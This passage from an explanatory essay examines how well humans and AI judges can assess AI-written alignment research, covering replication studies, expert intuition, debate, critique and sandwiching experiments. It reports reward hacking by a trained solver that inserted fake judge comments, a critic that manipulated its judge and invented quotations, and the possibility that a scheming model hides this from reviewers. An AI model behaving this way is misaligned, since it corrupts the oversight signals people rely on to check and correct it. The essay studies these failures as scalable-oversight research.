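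AI-written research may be even harder to judge. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated plans that AI agents had written for a lung cancer study, and their measured agreement on overall quality was negative. This means, roughly, that two experts' ratings of the same plan were no more alike than ratings of different plans. The study was small, and the low agreement may have been due to a poor rating form or too little variation between the plans.

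### Results that reviewers had approved

Repeating a study's experiments is a better test of whether reviewers were right than counting its citations, which measure attention. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 researchers repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. They used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to comment on the replication plans.

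Reviewers had approved all of the original studies, 97% of which reported a statistically significant result. Only 36% of the replications found one, with rates of about 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology. The replications had enough participants that about 92% should have succeeded if the original effects were real and as large as reported. A replication can fail by chance or because its method differed, so these figures don't show that the other results were false.

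The errors also tended to be overestimates. If they had been random, larger effects in some replications would have balanced smaller ones in others, but the average effect fell by half. This is probably because researchers and journals prefer positive results, so a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to be published. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of systematic flaw, and here it arose in a field where people did all the research. Psychologists could discover it because they could safely rerun the studies.

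The strength of the original evidence predicted successful replication better than the research teams' experience did. This suggests caution in judging research by who produced it.

### When experience leads to good judgement

Experts in some fields judge well without being able to explain how. Klein had long studied firefighters and others with impressive intuition, while much of Kahneman's work had shown that professionals' intuition was often wrong. They set out to debate the matter in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. Intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

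Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, and some of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature. But they soon learned from the blood test whether they had been right.

Kahneman's own early experience was different. In the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. The two psychologists concluded that confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgement is accurate.

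Of the four alignment tasks, tuning a method against a benchmark meets both conditions, because every attempt gets a score. Designing an honesty test partly meets them. A researcher who reads thousands of transcripts may learn to notice when a model suspects it is being tested, if later evidence confirms the suspicion. Someone who chooses research directions gets feedback years later, from a handful of projects, and none about the directions nobody took. Nobody has yet had feedback on whether a highly capable model was scheming, and the signs of scheming may change from one generation of models to the next. An experienced researcher could therefore feel sure about an overall safety assessment without any skill at making one.

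Researchers could provide some of the missing practice by planting hidden aims in some models but not others, asking people to judge whether each model has one, and immediately telling them the answer. This would make people better at recognizing planted aims, but perhaps not aims that weren't planted.

Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1970 experiment in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people judge the same case differently on different days and a formula does not. A model trained on researchers' ratings could likewise do better than the researchers by being more consistent, though it would still learn the mistakes they share.

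### One claim, judged in three ways

Researchers have proposed several kinds of scalable oversight to help people judge AI work. Suppose a team runs the coding-jobs experiment from the rubric example. The model tells the impatient manager about the failed tests in 196 of 200 jobs, and an agent concludes in its report that the experiment shows the model is honest. A reviewer has to decide whether to accept that claim.

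With *critique*, a second model reads the report and every transcript, then lists possible flaws. It might point out that in 60 of the jobs, the model mentions in its reasoning that the situation could be a test. The reviewer opens some of those transcripts, confirms this and rejects the claim. This takes minutes, whereas finding the flaw without the critic could have taken days. If the critic finds nothing, Wentworth's point about omissions still applies.

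With *recursive decomposition*, the reviewer splits the claim into smaller questions. Did the model know that the tests had failed? Did it have a reason to lie? Did it believe the manager was real? Are these jobs like its ordinary work? The reviewer then splits any question that is still too hard. "Did it believe the manager was real?" might become "How often does its reasoning mention a test?" and "Do its internals show signs of suspicion?" People or models answer the smallest questions, and those answers are used to answer the larger ones and finally to judge the claim. Developers can then train a model to give the final answer directly and use it as an assistant on larger claims.

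In *debate*, one copy of a model defends the claim, another attacks it, and the reviewer picks a winner. The attacker points to the 60 jobs. The defender replies that the model was just as truthful in the other 140. The attacker answers that a model can suspect a test without writing down its suspicion. The reviewer now has to settle only this last point, rather than judge the whole experiment. In training, the winner gets the reward, so each copy learns to expose the other's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, argued that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

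### Early experiments

Several early experiments on debate used hard questions about a long passage of text. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer these questions. Later researchers hid the passage from the judge and let the debaters quote it. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges in this setting. But another 2024 study, by Kenton and others, found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

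Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. Finding evidence would still be useful in alignment. Someone who can't read 100,000 transcripts is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the passage. A debater who quotes the one alarming transcript helps, although the judge must still decide what it means.

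Studies in 2022 and 2024 found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models also invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote better critiques, but that their own work was harder to critique.

### Debate with human judges

Recent experiments have compared people's answers before and after they get help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for the largest of these, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each question offered one true and one false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

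Some judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Instead of reading a debate, others questioned a single AI consultant, which sometimes argued for the false statement. The researchers also tried AI models as judges.

| Judge | Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, singly | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, singly | Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
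| People, groups voting by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultant | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved by 16 points after they read a debate, which is unlikely to be luck. However, they happened to start 10 points below the consultant group, so they had more room to improve. Final accuracy differed by less, at 57.6% for the debate group and 48.8% for the consultant group. The percentages imply only about 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Guessing would give 50%, so a single person who had read a debate was still not a reliable judge.

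Groups did better when the researchers combined the members' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate didn't help. Confidence was informative, unlike in Kahneman's experience with officer candidates. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Confidence might be less informative on questions where nobody has ever learned the answer.

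An earlier experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Participants' accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 after a consultancy.

### Specialists checking AI research reports

The judges in these experiments were laypeople, but specialists also struggle to judge AI-written research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports that AI had written to answer the specialists' own questions. The researchers hid some claims among them whose correct labels they already knew. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly, although part of their pay depended on how well they did on them.

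The researchers had planted an error in four fifths of the hidden claims. The specialists must therefore have mislabelled between 24% and 49% of the planted errors, however their mistakes were split between claims with and without a planted error.

AI agents then checked the same claims. When an agent disagreed with the current label, it had to give evidence, and the specialist decided which answer was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Part of the gain may come simply from looking at the claims again. Still, this is the most encouraging result on research itself, and fits the view that people are better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors unprompted.

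The method still leaves in place any error that the specialist and the agents all miss, because a specialist reviews a label only when an agent challenges it. Seeing an AI's answer can also make a person's own judgement worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, emphasizes how hard it is to help judges who have seen the output of an AI they know is usually right.

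### When the judge is another AI

People can't read every debate that training requires, so developers would have to use AI judges for most of them. As the table shows, debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. Carro and colleagues suggest that many of the models already knew the facts, so debate could add little. In that case, the experiment is a poor test of debate on questions the judge can't answer alone.

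Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when a critic will help. In five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker AI judge, the judge assessed proposed solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, with and without a critic. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that counts right and wrong solutions equally, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

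The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic wrote instead of taking it on trust. In the pairs with no gain, the judges did much less checking once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a critic, at least on problems with known answers. Rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave most of the gain with less work.

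Using many AI judges helps less than their number suggests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates how strongly the errors of judges running on the same model are correlated, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On one test the correlation was about 0.7 for one family of models and at least 0.94 for another. By a standard formula, *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so at 0.7, a hundred judges are equivalent to about 1.4. Mixing families did not make the errors independent either, at least when all the judges got the same instructions. This weakens the hope that a mixture of models would restore the diversity Pfau values, though it doesn't show how correlated human reviewers' errors are.

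Letting the judges talk to each other can make their judgments worse. In Carro's panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The panels of identical copies drifted towards the majority whether or not it was right, and a developer could mistake this for a growing consensus.

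### Training a model against a critic

Debate can only provide a training signal if it keeps working while the models learn to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model learned to play two roles, a solver that wrote solutions and a critic that attacked them. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

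Without a critic, the solver reached 72.6% accuracy and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with an answer check reached 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training with an answer check.

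Staying at the peak matters more than the two extra points because developers can't always tell when accuracy starts to fall. On mathematics they can, and can then go back to an earlier version, but on research that nobody can grade they would see only the rising reward.

The critic found ways to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think models will probably learn to manipulate the judge by default unless developers restrict them in some similar way. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. A word limit is tolerable when the critic is pointing out an algebra mistake, but explaining why ten safety studies share a doubtful assumption might take more words.

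In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the *correct* verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they trained the critic to classify solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. An AI that identifies the correct answer can therefore still have trouble convincing a weaker judge of it. Kenton and colleagues consider it an open question whether debate will work on fuzzy tasks, where a plausible argument may be harder to tell from a sound one.

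### Parts that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues think simpler methods can also improve human judgement, such as choosing and training reviewers carefully or making agents point out their important decisions. They doubt these will be enough for an overall safety assessment, but they also have two objections to the more elaborate methods.

One problem is that some of the smaller questions still require judgement. In the debate about the honesty experiment, the reviewer was left with the single question of how much it means that a model's reasoning never mentions a test. That question is narrower than the original claim, but experts could still disagree about it. Most proposals assume that a person can answer each small question correctly. If everyone misjudges one that matters, the whole assessment may be wrong.

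Despite this objection, Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Some parts clearly are, such as counting how many transcripts mention a test. Nobody has measured how often this is true of the parts that matter most in a safety assessment.

The other objection is that existing methods have no good way to put the parts back together when each is uncertain and the uncertainties are connected. This problem doesn't arise in a deductive argument, where the conclusion is true if every step is, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. If an assessment has 20 parts, each 99% likely to be right, and the conclusion needs all of them, then the conclusion is 99% likely to be right if the parts always fail together, but only 80% likely if no two ever do. The chance of an error is therefore anywhere between 1% and 20%, even if reviewers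 have judged every part perfectly. In this example, shared errors make the conclusion more likely to be right, but they can also make it less likely, as with the ten papers that shared an assumption, where people who treated the evidence as independent were far too confident.

Newer forms of debate address part of this. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument too tangled for anyone to find the flaw. So far the work is mainly theoretical. A year later, Irving and three co-authors wrote that existing methods don't handle correlated evidence satisfactorily, so he evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved.

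### Compressing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving reviewers fewer studies to combine. From time to time, an agent would design a few completely new studies that capture everything learned from a large body of research. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones. The accuracy of its predictions would measure how well the new studies capture the original research, so developers could use it as a score in training.

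People could then examine five studies closely instead of skimming 5,000, and would be more likely to notice an assumption that all five share. Unlike a selection of existing papers, the new studies could also be designed to be as informative as possible.

But the score rewards faithfulness to the original research, including its mistakes. If all 5,000 papers assume that models can't recognize a test, the best compression will lead the second agent to the same wrong conclusions. The second agent might also predict well because it already shares the first one's beliefs, which would make the new studies look more informative than they are. Developers could check for this by testing how well the second agent predicts without seeing any studies.

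### What success with non-experts would show

To test any of these methods, researchers need questions that are hard for the judge but have a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues recommend questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. The non-experts get help from an AI, and the experts' answers show whether the help worked. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the AI's ability often lies between that of the two groups. Bowkis and colleagues propose using it on tasks where the pieces of evidence are connected in complicated ways, a kind of task that debate experiments have so far mostly avoided.

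Good results would show that a method can help people judge research that is beyond their own knowledge. For an overall safety assessment, the method would have to help experts judge what is beyond anyone's knowledge, and the two cases differ in important ways.

When a non-expert judges a question in physics, the right answer is probably somewhere in the AI's training data, so at least one debater can argue from knowledge. Whether a new model is scheming is in nobody's training data. The condition that Elasky and colleagues found, that the critic must be better than the judge, may then fail. (If the critic is a copy of the model under assessment, it might know the answer and have a reason to hide it.)

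Sandwiching also assumes that the experts are right, so it can reveal mistakes that only the non-experts make, but not mistakes that both groups make. If a method led non-experts to a correct answer that the experts had missed, the experiment would count that as a failure.

The gap in ability between the judge and the AI will also grow. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight in 2025, and debate did best for a given gap. But every kind succeeded less often as the AI became stronger relative to its overseer. Researchers could measure this decline for research questions by repeating a sandwiching experiment at several levels of expertise. For example, they could help undergraduates match doctoral students, then help doctoral students match specialists. If the benefit shrank at each step, they would have little reason to expect the help to benefit specialists much.

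A stronger test would check reviewers' judgments against later replications instead of expert opinion. Before the replications began, reviewers could predict which results would hold up, some working alone and others with help from an AI critic or debate. In 2008, reviewers at three leading journals approved a set of results of which only about a third later replicated, so the test would include many errors, some of them shared by experts. Recent alignment results would suit the test best, since another team can often repeat an experiment on a small model within days. If AI help made reviewers clearly better at predicting the outcomes, that would be evidence that it works even where expert opinion is wrong, though only for mistakes that repeating an experiment can expose.
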